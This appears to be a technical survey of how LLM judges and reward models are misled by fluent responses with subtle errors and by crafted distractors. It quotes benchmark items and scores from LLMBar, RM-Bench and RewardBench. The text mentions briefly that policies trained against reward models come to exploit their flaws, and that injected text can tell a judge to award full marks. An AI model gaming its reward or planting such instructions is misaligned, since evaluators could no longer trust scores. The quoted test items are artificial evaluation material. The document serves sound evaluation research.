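# Subtle errors and crafted distractors in the judging of language model responses

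## What LLM judges do and the two failures defined

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text to produce text, and an LLM judge is one prompted to assess the responses of other models. It reads an instruction and one or more responses, then returns a score or names the better response. The practice spread in 2023, when existing tests were no longer adequate for chat assistants. Multiple-choice tests could not distinguish an assistant that users liked from the untuned model it was built on, and metrics that measure overlap with a reference answer did not help with open questions. Human raters could do the work, but they were slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a strong model instead and called the approach "LLM-as-a-judge". Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the study's human experts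 on 85% of votes, and the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

That result did not show how judges handle fluent responses that contain a subtle error, or engaging responses that do something other than the instructed task. Both kinds tend to mislead judges.

### What a judge and a reward model receive and return

Zheng and colleagues distinguished three set-ups. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, for instance out of ten. Reference-guided grading adds a reference answer, written by a person or a model, for the judge to compare against. The choice matters for small errors because separate scores may not reflect a slight difference between two answers. Pairwise comparison sets the two side by side, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of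 models.

The simplest prompt in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tells the model to pick the better of two outputs, without explaining its choice or answering "both" or "neither". Other prompts ask for a written critique before or after the verdict, and some supply a rubric. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of rubric, in which each question has its own list of weighted criteria and the judge marks each criterion true or false. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a response that meets criteria of weight 3 and 1 but misses one of weight 2 scores 4/6, or 0.67. If the judge wrongly marked the weight-3 criterion false, the score would fall to 0.17.

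A reward model does a narrower job. It receives the instruction and one response and returns a number, with no explanation. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, set out the standard recipe. The training data are triples: an instruction x, a response c that raters chose, and a response r that they rejected. Training lowers the loss

−log σ(R(x, c) − R(x, r)),

where R is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the score of the chosen response pulls ahead of the other. Only the gap counts, so a score of 4.5 means nothing by itself. Nor does the formula contain the reason for the raters' choice. If they tended to choose longer answers, a model that has learned to reward length will lower the loss too.

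LLM judges and reward models are no longer clearly distinct. Some reward models now write out a rationale before they choose, and in *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) regard LLM judges as a generative form of reward model because developers can also train on a judge's preferences. They still differ in that a judge in the strict sense needs only a prompt, while a reward model is trained on preferences.

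### Where the verdicts go

Models now score other models in benchmarks, in checks of applications, and in training from human feedback, according to Lail and Markham (2026) in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. Earlier, in *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) combined several uses in one simulator, where prompted models stand in for human raters. Its benchmark compares responses to 805 instructions from the model under test and from a fixed rival, OpenAI's Davinci003. The win rate is the share of instructions on which the judges prefer the model under test.

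AlpacaFarm also includes best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from a model (1,024 by default) and returns the one with the highest reward. Training with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead adjusts the model itself so that its responses receive higher rewards. PPO raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 44% to 55%.

The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on how the judge is used. On a benchmark, scattered mistakes partly cancel out, but a consistent bias toward polish raises the score of every polished model. Mistakes do more harm in best-of-n because it selects the highest-scoring draft, and among 1,024 drafts there is a fair chance that one scores higher than it deserves. Training repeats this selection over many updates. The familiar result, which Dubois and colleagues reproduced, is over-optimisation, in which a model comes to exploit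 the reward model's flaws.

Zhang and colleagues varied how an LLM judge gave its verdicts and found that higher judging accuracy did not always come with a better trained model. However, another LLM did the final grading, so their comparison was not independent of LLM judging.

### A response that does not answer, and a response that is wrong

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar, a set of test pairs on following instructions. In one pair, the question is what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The first response says in a single line that there was an independence referendum. The second is a paragraph that repeats the date and then describes Catalonia's location in Spain, its language, its economy, its independence movement and the debate about its future, but never names an event of that day.

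The single line is the better response, and the paragraph is a distractor response. A distractor response reads well but does not do what the instruction asked, though it may contain no false statements. If someone wrote it for a test, as here, it is called a crafted distractor.

One wrong word can cause the other failure. RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, has three answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat sealed in a box with a radioactive atom is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer identifies the idea as quantum superposition, in which a system is in two states at once. The second answer is the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which links particles so that the state of one affects the other. The third keeps the wrong word and adds a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. One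 reward model scored the correct answer 4.48, the short wrong answer 4.47 and the longer wrong answer 4.66.

The usual scoring rule counts the first comparison as correct because this model scores the correct answer a hundredth of a point higher. The logistic function in the training loss converts that gap to a 50.2% preference for the correct answer, which is barely better than chance. Against the longer wrong answer, the preference for the correct answer falls to 45.5%.

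Both wrong answers are subtle-error responses because they address the instruction and read well but contain a substantive error. The error may be one of fact, as here, of reasoning, or of scope, as when an answer claims too much or drops an important qualification. Defending the correct label can require some knowledge of the subject. In the formal treatment, the atom and the cat are entangled, so a physicist might call the second answer badly worded rather than false. Liu and colleagues count it as wrong because entanglement is not the core idea of the thought experiment.

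The two failures need different checks. A reader who has never heard of the referendum can still catch the Catalonia paragraph by rereading the question, because the question asks for an event and the paragraph gives none. Rereading doesn't help with the question about the cat, since all three answers respond to it, so the reader has to know or look up what the two terms mean.

Tan and colleagues apply these checks in order: first whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. When the question is what the capital of Spain is, they rank "1+1=2" below "Barcelona" because the sum, though true, doesn't attempt to answer the question. This ranking is open to doubt in practice, since a user will ignore "1+1=2" but might believe "Barcelona". Still, the order gives a fixed rule for labelling pairs of responses.

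*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the differences within a pair in much the same way. A difference is material if it affects factual correctness, the validity of the reasoning or an explicit requirement. Length, decorative formatting and filler are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. These features, along with detail, tone and fluency, make up a response's surface quality. The exception matters because a word limit, for example, makes length a constraint, meaning a requirement that a judge can check.

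Some responses fail in both ways. Another LLMBar pair answers a request for a science project that high-school students could enter in a national competition, with a concrete plan in as much detail as possible. One response plans an eco-friendly alternative to plastic water bottles. The other plans a home-made time machine, in a more polished tone and a better format. The time machine seems to fit the wording of the request, since it is a project with a plan, but the students could not use the plan because a time machine is impossible to build. LLMBar treats this as a failure to follow the instruction, though a judge needs a fact about the world to notice it. Conversely, JudgeBench's pairs test correctness, but a wrong response there may have failed the instruction instead.

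Position bias, a judge's tendency to favor a response for its place in the prompt, is distinct from both failures. Zheng and colleagues isolated it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce two answers of similar quality. When the answers were swapped, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in only 23.8%, and in 75% it favored whichever answer came first. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the two answers apart. Swapping the order reveals position bias, but it does not change the Catalonia paragraph, which is equally long and detailed in either position.

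A third problem is an attack on the judge's prompt using text that contains instructions to the judge, such as a line in a response telling it to award full marks. Distractor and subtle-error responses contain no such instructions and mislead the judge through their answers.

### Three measures and their chance levels

Because of position bias, careful tests present every pair twice, once in each order. Three measures summarise the verdicts. Average accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Positional agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response both times. Both-orders accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge gets right both times.

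Suppose a judge sees ten pairs, each in both orders, and so gives 20 verdicts. It is right in both orders on five pairs and wrong in both on two. On the other three, it picks a different response when the order changes, so it is right once per pair. In total, 13 of its 20 verdicts are correct. The table compares this judge with three artificial ones.

| Judge, on ten pairs | Right twice | Wrong twice | Flipped | Average accuracy | Positional agreement | Both-orders accuracy |
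|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 5 | 2 | 3 | 65% | 70% | 50% |
| Independent guessing (expected) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always the first response | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Always the polished, wrong response | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last row shows why positional agreement is not a sign of quality. A judge that is misled by surface quality every time is perfectly consistent. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore require both verdicts to name the better response, because they consider a stably wrong judge no more fit for use than an unstable one.

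If ties are not allowed, any two of the measures determine the third. A flipped pair contributes one correct verdict out of two, so both-orders accuracy equals average accuracy minus half the share of flipped pairs. In the example, that is 65% minus 15%, or 50%. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 139 hard pairs, each with an error planted in one answer. Its average accuracy was 51.1%, close to what guessing would give, and its both-orders accuracy was 38.8%. It therefore flipped on only about 24% of the pairs, while random guessing would have flipped about half, and it was wrong in both orders on about 37%. Most of its verdicts were stable, but nearly half of the stable ones were wrong.

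The 25% chance level for both-orders accuracy assumes that the judge's two guesses are independent. A judge that picks one response for an irrelevant reason and sticks with it after the swap will be right in both orders half the time. The chance level is also 50% for a reward model that scores each response separately, because order doesn't affect its scores. A reward model with 45% accuracy is therefore doing worse than chance, while a judge with 45% both-orders accuracy may be well above independent guessing.

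Published scores also differ in how they handle ties. JudgeBench credits a judge that chooses the correct response in one order and declares a tie in the other, but counts contradictory verdicts and double ties as wrong. This scoring is slightly more lenient than both-orders accuracy.

### Why agreement with human preferences does not expose these failures

All three measures require a known correct verdict. Researchers call the verdict they treat as correct the gold label, and they call a test of a judge against gold labels a meta-evaluation. Early meta-evaluations used human raters' preferences on ordinary pairs of responses as gold labels, and many of those preferences reflect taste.

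Zeng and colleagues give an example from AlpacaFarm's data in which the instruction was to write one question that requires a yes or no answer. One response asks whether you had lunch today, the other asks whether you attended the meeting, and the lunch question is labeled better. In a second dataset, two one-line refusals to hack into Tina's Facebook differ in their last two words, yet one is still labeled better. Whether a judge agrees with such labels does not show how well it judges.

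Agreement between raters gives an idea of how common this is. Zeng and colleagues cite 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced, and compare both to a chance level of 50%. The comparison is unfair for MT-Bench because the 63% comes from a count that includes ties, and under that count two random raters would agree 33% of the time. Without ties, the experts agreed on 81% of votes, against a chance level of 50%. AlpacaFarm's raters had to choose one of two responses, so 50% is the correct chance level for its 66%. GPT-4 agreed with them about as often, at 65%.

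Even the higher figure would not make ordinary preferences a good test for the two failures. Suppose that a hidden error decided which response was better in one pair in twenty. A judge that missed every one of these errors would lose at most five percentage points of agreement, which is easy to overlook when raters disagree with each other on a fifth of the votes. It would lose nothing if the raters had missed the errors too, and Tan and colleagues argue that crowd workers often miss errors on difficult questions. Easy comparisons also raise the overall figure. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

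LLMBar keeps only pairs in which one response is objectively better at following the instruction. Zeng and colleagues discarded pairs like the two above and repaired others. One instruction asked for a sentence to be "inverted", which could mean negating or rearranging it, so they rewrote the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion and corrected one of the responses to match. They then had 80 of the finished pairs each judged by two co-authors who had not helped with the curation, and the two chose the same response 94% of the time.

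The change of labels also changed how the judges compared with one another. Judges built on weak and strong models had scored much alike on MT-Bench and two other older sets, but their scores differed widely on LLMBar's crafted pairs. Part of that gap is due to selection, since Zeng and colleagues had kept the pairs that judges built on ChatGPT, one of the weaker models, tended to get wrong.

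## Responses to a different question that look better than the right answer

One easy way to get a distractor is to take a good response to a different instruction. Zeng and colleagues built most of the crafted distractors in LLMBar on this idea, and later benchmarks have reused their pairs. LLMBar contains 419 pairs of outputs, each with an instruction and a gold label.

The authors drew 100 of the pairs, called natural, from two existing preference datasets, and kept or repaired those with an objectively better response. In one, the instruction is to predict imaginatively what happens when a chicken walks into a library. In the better response, the chicken explores the shelves for new books. In the other, people find it disruptive and ask it to leave, which is more plausible but not imaginative. For the remaining 319 pairs, called adversarial, the authors deliberately produced a worse response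 that would look good but fail to follow the instruction.

### Four ways to build a distractor

The instructions for the adversarial pairs come from Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT, three public collections that developers use to train chat models. In most cases the correct output O₁ comes either from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned to follow instructions or from the same collection as the instruction. The four subsets differ in how the distractor O₂ was obtained.

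Neighbor, the largest subset with 134 pairs, borrows O₂ from a similar instruction in the same collection. The retrieval rule is

I′ = arg max sim(I, I″), taken over all I″ in D with sim(I, I″) < ε.

Here I is the instruction that the judge will see, D is the collection it came from, and I″ stands for each instruction in D in turn. The function sim is the cosine similarity between two sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It approaches 1 when two sentences mean nearly the same thing. The arg max picks the instruction with the highest similarity to I below the threshold ε. If ε is 0.9 and three candidates have similarities of 0.96, 0.85 and 0.40, the rule skips the first as a likely paraphrase and returns the second. Without the threshold, it would return I itself or a rewording of I, whose answer would also be correct for I.

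The small LLaMA model then answers I to produce O₁. O₂ is the response already paired with I′ in the collection. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote the responses in Alpaca, people wrote those in OpenAssistant, and ChatGPT wrote those in ShareGPT. The distractor therefore tends to come from a better writer than the correct response.

One pair begins with the instruction to calculate the surface area of a cube with side length 4. Its nearest neighbor below the similarity ceiling asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube in general. LLaMA answered the first with only "144", which the authors corrected to 96, since a cube has six square faces and 6 × 4² = 96. The distractor is Alpaca's answer to the general question, a short explanation that ends in the formula 6s². The formula is right, but a judge could reject the answer either because it leaves the user to work out the number they asked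 for or because it says to multiply the side "by itself twice", which doesn't give the formula that follows.

The 92 pairs of GPTInst use neighboring instructions written by GPT-4 rather than retrieved ones. The prompt asked for an instruction closely related to the original, whose correct response would resemble a correct response to the original but not be one. ChatGPT then answered the new instruction to produce O₂. ChatGPT was also tried for writing the instructions, but it failed nearly every time. GPT-4 mostly swapped a word or phrase in the original, so these pairs are less varied than those in Neighbor.

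In one example, the user asks what the phrase "smaller fish to fry" means. To create the distractor, GPT-4 changed "smaller" to "bigger", and ChatGPT explained that "bigger fish to fry" means having more important matters to attend to. The correct response explains the original phrase as dealing with small or simple tasks before large ones. The gold label is defensible because only this response addresses the phrase that the user typed. However, "bigger fish to fry" is the established idiom, and a user who typed "smaller" may have misremembered it. The distractor would be more useful to that user, although it doesn't mention that the phrase was changed.

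Small substitutions can also leave the meaning of a question almost unchanged. GPT-4 turned a question about why people feel remorse over immoral actions into one about guilt over unethical behavior, and a good answer to either would largely answer the other. Every pair was checked by hand for this reason, and the quality of the labels depends more on that check than on the generation method.

For GPTOut (47 pairs), GPT-4 was given the original instruction, with no neighboring instruction, and asked for a response that looks correct but is unhelpful. Most of its attempts were either correct or obviously bad. One explained why 4/16 equals 1/4 by describing the number 4 as playing hide and seek in the fraction. In one of the pairs that was kept, the instruction is "Make up a nickname for me." The distractor offers the nickname "Nickname", while the preferred response offers none and asks the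 user for an interesting fact about themselves. A strict reader could object that the preferred response doesn't follow the instruction either. The prompt for this subset also allowed incorrect responses, so some of its pairs may test subtle errors more than distractors.

The authors wrote the 46 Manual pairs themselves, including the pairs about Catalonia and the time machine, after seeing what had worked in the other subsets.

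### The filter and its effect on the scores

Most candidates made in these ways would not fool a judge, so Zeng and colleagues kept only the hard ones. They ran four ChatGPT-based judges on each candidate in both orders, which gave eight labels, and dropped the candidate if most of the labels were correct. Keeping the test items that a chosen set of judges tends to get wrong is called adversarial filtering.

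The rule puts a ceiling on how well those judges can do. Let kᵢ be the number of correct labels on candidate i. A majority of eight is five, so a candidate survives only if kᵢ is 4 or less. Over N surviving candidates, the share of correct labels is

(k₁ + k₂ + … + k_N) / 8N ≤ 4N / 8N = 50%.

The ceiling applies to the four judges together, so one of them could exceed it if the others did worse. In practice the share of correct labels would usually fall well below 50%, because candidates with fewer than four correct labels also survive. If all eight labels were coin flips, 64% of candidates would survive and only 39% of their labels would be correct, so selection alone would make the judges look worse than chance.

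ChatGPT scored 32.0% on the adversarial set with a plain prompt. A second run would not bring that score back to 50%, as it would with coin flips, because ChatGPT ran at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same output each time. The score is therefore partly fixed by the setup.

The ceiling does not apply exactly to the finished pairs, because the authors edited some of them after filtering. When the judges voted on the cube question, they chose between the wrong number, 144, and the correct general formula. Preferring the formula was reasonable, but a vote for it counted as an error and helped to keep the pair. The authors replaced 144 with 96 only after the vote, so the filter does not guarantee that ChatGPT would still choose the formula.

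The filter did not use GPT-4, so it did not lower GPT-4's score of 73.1% in the same way. It probably still lowered the score, because it removed pairs that ChatGPT found easy, and most of those would have been easy for GPT-4 too. Since the remaining distractors were chosen for their difficulty, the score is weak evidence of how often GPT-4 would prefer an ordinary off-task response.

However, selection cannot fully explain scores below chance. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat also had no part in the filter, and it scored 32.6%. Its preferences may be close enough to ChatGPT's that the filter selected against it too, but even then, both models must have favored these distractors.

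### Scores with a plain prompt in 2023

The table gives average accuracy in percent for LLMBar's simplest prompt. The final column is the unweighted mean of the four adversarial subsets. The last three rows show models trained on preferences, which did not receive such a prompt.

| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
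| PaLM 2 | 82.0 | 51.1 | 66.8 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76.0 | 44.4 | 45.1 | 56.4 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 77.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 55.3 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| ChatGPT | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 | 32.0 |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, human labels | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 | 38.0 |
| AlpacaFarm reward model, LLM labels | 68.0 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 59.6 | 26.1 | 31.1 |
| SteamSHP preference model | 63.5 | 23.1 | 26.1 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 31.1 |

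Neighbor was the hardest subset for GPT-4, ChatGPT and LLaMA-2, and the last two chose the correct response on it less than a fifth of the time. These models are now several generations old and their scores are outdated, but the pattern across subsets is still informative.

Most of these mistakes persisted when the order of the two responses was swapped. On Neighbor, GPT-4 kept the same choice after the swap on 89.6% of pairs. This rate and its accuracy imply that it was right in both orders on 79 of the 134 pairs, wrong in both on 41, and changed its choice on 14. ChatGPT was right in both orders on six pairs and wrong in both on 92. Swapping the order and discarding inconsistent verdicts would therefore have removed few of these errors.

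Falcon avoided the distractors more often than ChatGPT (47.6% against 32.0%), mainly because its choices depended less on the content of the responses. It tended to choose by position, which pulls any judge's accuracy toward 50%. When the order of the responses was swapped, it kept the same choice on only 39.7% of adversarial pairs.

The unweighted mean also slightly inflates the judges' scores, since it counts the 47 pairs of GPTOut as much as the 134 of Neighbor. Weighting by the number of pairs lowers GPT-4's score from 73.1% to 71.2% and ChatGPT's from 32.0% to 27.7%.

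The reward models did no better than the weak LLM judges. Of the two from AlpacaFarm, the one trained on human labels scored 38.0% and the one trained on LLM labels scored 31.1%. SteamSHP, a preference model that reads both outputs and picks one, also scored 31.1%. Choosing between such responses at random would have been more accurate than using any of the three. On the natural pairs, they reached only 63.5% to 70.0%.

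People found the pairs much easier. Two expert co-authors each judged the same 80 pairs without knowing the labels. They agreed on 57 of the 60 adversarial pairs (95%) and 18 of the 20 natural pairs (90%). These samples are too small to show that people found the natural pairs harder, since the 95% confidence intervals run from about 86% to 99% for the adversarial pairs and from about 68% to 99% for the natural ones.

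If each expert erred independently and equally often, 95% agreement would correspond to about 97% accuracy, so the human lead over GPT-4 is large by either measure. But the experts had an advantage because they were asked which output better followed the instruction, whereas the plain prompt asked GPT-4 for the output that was "better for the given instruction". A judge that weighs general usefulness under that wording has not clearly misunderstood its task. In line with this, GPT-4 did better when the prompt told it to prioritize following the instruction. The experts were also co-authors who knew what the benchmark was for, and raters from outside the project might have agreed less often.

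### Why the distractor wins

LLMBar shows that these judges preferred the distractors, but it is less clear about why. A judge might mistake a response on the same topic for one that follows the instruction, because an explanation of cubes and surface areas shares most of its vocabulary with a question about the surface area of a cube. It might mistake detail for helpfulness and so prefer a paragraph to a number. Or it might favor the prose of a stronger model, whatever the topic or length.

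Neighbor cannot separate these causes because, by design, its distractors are on closely related topics, come from a better writer, and often contain more information. GPTInst has the same problem when the small LLaMA model wrote the correct response and ChatGPT wrote the distractor.

GPTOut offers a partial contrast because GPT-4 wrote its distractors for the original instruction, not for a different question. If judges mainly confused an answer to a nearby question with an answer to the question asked, they should do better on GPTOut than on Neighbor. The weak judges did. LLaMA-2 rose from 19.0% on Neighbor to 55.3% on GPTOut, ChatGPT from 17.9% to 43.6%, and the reward model trained on LLM labels from 17.9% to 59.6%. This is only weak evidence that topical match is one cause, because the subsets also differ in who wrote the distractors and in the kind of failure. Length also doesn't always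 favor the distractor in GPTOut. For example, the reply that offers "Nickname" is shorter than the response it competes with. GPT-4's own score on the subset is hard to interpret because it wrote the distractors, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge may have given it an unfair advantage.

When GPT-4 scored each output separately from 0 to 9, its accuracy on the adversarial set was 74.0%, almost the same as when it compared the two outputs directly. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 errs mainly because seeing the outputs side by side makes the weaker prose look worse. The same check was uninformative for ChatGPT because it gave both outputs the same score on 41% to 54% of pairs, depending on the subset.

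Another experiment in the same paper changed only the instruction and kept the same two responses, so their length, tone and authorship did not change. Each pair had a helpful response and a deliberately unhelpful one written by GPT-4. In the normal version, the instruction was an ordinary request and the helpful response was correct. In the negated version, a prefix asked for an unhelpful response, which made the unhelpful one correct. A judge that always chose the same response in both versions would therefore have accuracies on the two versions that add up to 100%.

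LLaMA-2 scored 99.2% on the normal version and 5.9% on the negated one because it chose the helpful response almost every time, whatever the instruction said. ChatGPT scored 99.2% and 20.3%, while GPT-4 scored 100% and 97.5%. The prompt told these judges to put compliance first, but the weaker ones still disregarded the instruction. ChatGPT was at a disadvantage because the negated pairs were filtered against it, and an earlier release of the model scored 84.7%. Requests for unhelpful responses are also unusual, and a judge may reasonably avoid choosing such a response.

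The experiment rules out the simplest explanation for GPT-4's errors on Neighbor, that the judge barely reads the instruction, and LLMBar does not offer another. A better design would have one model write both responses at the same length, so that they differed only in the question they answered. It could also show the judge each distractor again under the instruction it was written for. Preferring the distractor there and rejecting it under the original instruction would show that the judge can tell the two questions apart.

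### Later scores on the same pairs

Most later results for reward models come from *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which combines several older sets. Its Chat Hard category has 456 pairs, made up of all 419 from LLMBar and 37 from MT-Bench in which the two responses had similar ratings. Each pair counts equally toward the category score, so LLMBar's adversarial pairs account for 70% of it.

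The Chat Hard category separates reward models that score the same on ordinary chat pairs. Starling-RM-34B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B both scored 96.9% on the easier Chat category, but on Chat Hard Starling scored 57.2% and ArmoRM scored 76.8%, the best among the 20 leading open models. The lowest of the 20 scored 47.1%. Size alone did not determine the scores, since ArmoRM has less than a quarter as many parameters as Starling.

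A model can do poorly on distractors without its Chat Hard score showing it, because 137 of the pairs are natural or from MT-Bench. Starling scored 57.2%, or about 261 correct pairs. If it judged 80% of the 137 natural and MT-Bench pairs correctly, it was right on only about 47% of the adversarial ones, which is below chance. ArmoRM scored 76.8%, so it must have judged at least 67% of the adversarial pairs correctly, even if it made no mistakes on the others. GPT-4 with a plain prompt scored 76.5% on LLMBar in 2023, weighted by pairs. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, roughly matched that within a year, though the comparison is inexact because Chat Hard has 37 extra pairs and the two models judge differently.

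Small LLM judges have improved less than one might expect. *VERA* (2026), which proposes a method for training judges, averages accuracy over the four adversarial subsets and both orders, as Zeng and colleagues did. Its 8-billion-parameter judge scores 64.95%, up from 59.63% for the stronger baseline, and its 14-billion-parameter judge scores 70.18%, up from 57.05%. Three years on, a small judge trained for this task still scores about three points below GPT-4 with a plain prompt. The larger baseline does worse than the smaller one, so adding parameters did not by itself improve accuracy.

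For stronger models the evidence is less direct. Li and colleagues ran seven judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 419 LLMBar pairs. They report rank correlations for LLMBar but not the scores, which could be computed from the raw verdicts they describe releasing. Ranked by both-orders accuracy, the judges came out in nearly the same order on LLMBar as on a sample of RewardBench, with a correlation of 0.96. On the four other benchmarks, the correlation with LLMBar was 0.86. Some of the agreement with RewardBench is expected, because a quarter of that sample came from Chat Hard, which is mostly drawn from LLMBar. The correlations, based on only seven judges, indicate that the stronger ones tend to stay ahead, but don't show how many distractors still succeed.

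Li and colleagues also use the sets in ways their construction does not fully support. They treat the difference in performance between LLMBar's natural and adversarial pairs as a direct measure of robustness to style. But the adversarial distractors differ from the correct responses in both style and the question they answer, so a judge that does worse on the adversarial pairs may have been misled by either. They also treat Chat Hard as an approximate measure of sensitivity to factual errors, although the formula for the area of a cube is true even when it doesn't answer the question.

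*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested thirteen models on the adversarial pairs and found that their error rates correlated with its own measures of judge robustness. This implies that the pairs still separated those models at the end of 2025. However, the paper describes the quality differences in LLMBar as coarse and compares the set with the easy half of its own benchmark, although the same pairs had served as a stress test in 2023.

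Other recent uses of LLMBar make scores hard to compare. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests ways of reducing bias on 200 of its pairs. The paper describes all 419 pairs as adversarial, though nearly a quarter are natural, and GPT-4 scored 20 points higher on the natural pairs in 2023. A result on a mixture of the two kinds is therefore not comparable with the 73.1% for adversarial pairs. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the pairs to study whether a single verdict is reliable, collecting 30 verdicts on each pair from five open-weight judges under six versions of the prompt.

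### Whether the pairs have leaked into training data

A higher score on a public test may mean that the model was trained on material from the test, a problem usually called *contamination*. Zeng and colleagues published their 419 pairs in 2023, and RewardBench has also distributed all of them since 2024. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, contamination most often happens when developers collect training text from the web, but users can also paste test questions into a chat that later becomes training data.

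Much of LLMBar was in training data before the benchmark existed, because its instructions come from Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT. In Neighbor, the distractors were in training data too. A model tuned on Alpaca may have learned the general explanation of a cube's surface area word for word, as the correct response to the general question. This familiarity could make the distractor look more natural to the judge and so lower the judge's score.

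A shared instruction also leaks less than a shared pair, because a model that has seen the cube question with two unrelated answers has not learned which of LLMBar's two responses is labeled as better.

Searches for leaked test items can miss them. A standard method looks for runs of words that occur in both the training data and the test, and the textbook reports that runs of eight words had exposed several leaks between other datasets. The request for a nickname is only six words long, so a search for eight matching words would miss it. Such a search is also impossible when a model's developers do not disclose the training data. The alternative is to change the test items slightly and see whether the score falls. In the cube pair, changing the side length to 5 makes the correct answer 150 and leaves the distractor unchanged. Having memorised the original pair would not help a judge with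 the new one, but a judge that understood the question would do as well as before.

Scores can rise without any leak if developers train on pairs of the same kind. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained their reward models on about 82,000 pairs. About 8,500 of these come from OffsetBias, a collection meant to counter biases such as the preference for longer responses, in which the rejected responses look well formed but contain specific errors. Training on such pairs is a legitimate way to improve a reward model, but it makes LLMBar a less unfamiliar test than it was for the models of 2023. Higher scores on LLMBar may therefore reflect practice with crafted distractors more than a general improvement in reading instructions. The modest scores in *VERA* suggest that small judges, at least, have not simply memorised the labels. Whether closed models have done so will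 remain unknown until someone tests them on altered pairs.

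## Responses that break one requirement among several

A response that does the task but misses one of several requirements is a more ordinary failure than a distractor, which answers the wrong question. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example. The instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and the response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The response has two grammatical sentences, and the first avoids the letter, but the second contains it four times. Nothing in the topic or tone reveals the error, so a judge has to check that one constraint to find it.

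A checklist is a common way to make judges check each constraint in an instruction. A person or a model lists the constraints, and the judge marks each one as followed or broken. The response's score is the share of constraints it follows, so every constraint counts equally. Without a checklist, the judge has to identify the constraints on its own.

### Ranking responses by their constraints

In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested judges in both ways on 842 instructions and 6,011 responses. The instructions come from 14 older benchmarks, users of a chat platform, and a model that added constraints to simple requests. Each instruction has 5.4 constraints on average. Some continue a longer conversation, and others include a system prompt, which is text from a developer that sets rules for the whole conversation.

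For each instruction, a single model wrote all the responses, which limits differences in style within a pair. In LLMBar, by contrast, many distractors came from a better writer than the correct response. The better response is the longer one in 49% of pairs, so a judge can't identify it by length. The gold labels come mostly from people. Two annotators marked every constraint separately, and a third person settled their disagreements. Where a source benchmark supplied a script that could check a constraint, the label came from the script.

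Wen and colleagues turn these marks into a ranking using Pareto dominance, which places one response above another only if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. For example, a request to summarise a news story in bullet points within 100 words might get four responses.

| Response | Summary | Bullet points | Within 100 words | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
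| A: bulleted summary, 90 words | yes | yes | yes | 3/3 |
| B: bulleted summary, 130 words | yes | yes | no | 2/3 |
| C: summary in one paragraph, 130 words | yes | no | no | 1/3 |
| D: bulleted opinions on the story, 90 words | no | yes | yes | 2/3 |

A ranks above the other three, and B ranks above C. The rule cannot rank D against B or C, because in each pair each response follows a constraint that the other breaks. D follows twice as many constraints as C, but ranking them by the share followed would be misleading, since D is a distractor response that never summarises the story.

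The rule leaves out every pair that would require weighing a word limit against the task itself, but a judge in actual use has to decide those pairs too. Annotators then removed more pairs, such as those where both responses broke a constraint and the lower-ranked one broke it less badly. They kept 71% of the pairs the rule had produced, so the remaining ones are relatively clear.

### How often judges find the broken constraint

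Suppose a judge marks the four responses above correctly, except that it never detects when a response is too long. Of its 12 marks, 8 should be "followed" and 4 "broken", but it gives 10 "followed" and 2 "broken".

Precision (P) for broken constraints is the share of the judge's "broken" marks that are right, here 2/2. Recall (R) is the share of broken constraints that the judge found, here 2/4. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), which comes to 0.67. For followed constraints, the same judge has a precision of 8/10 and a recall of 8/8, so its F1 is higher, at 0.89.

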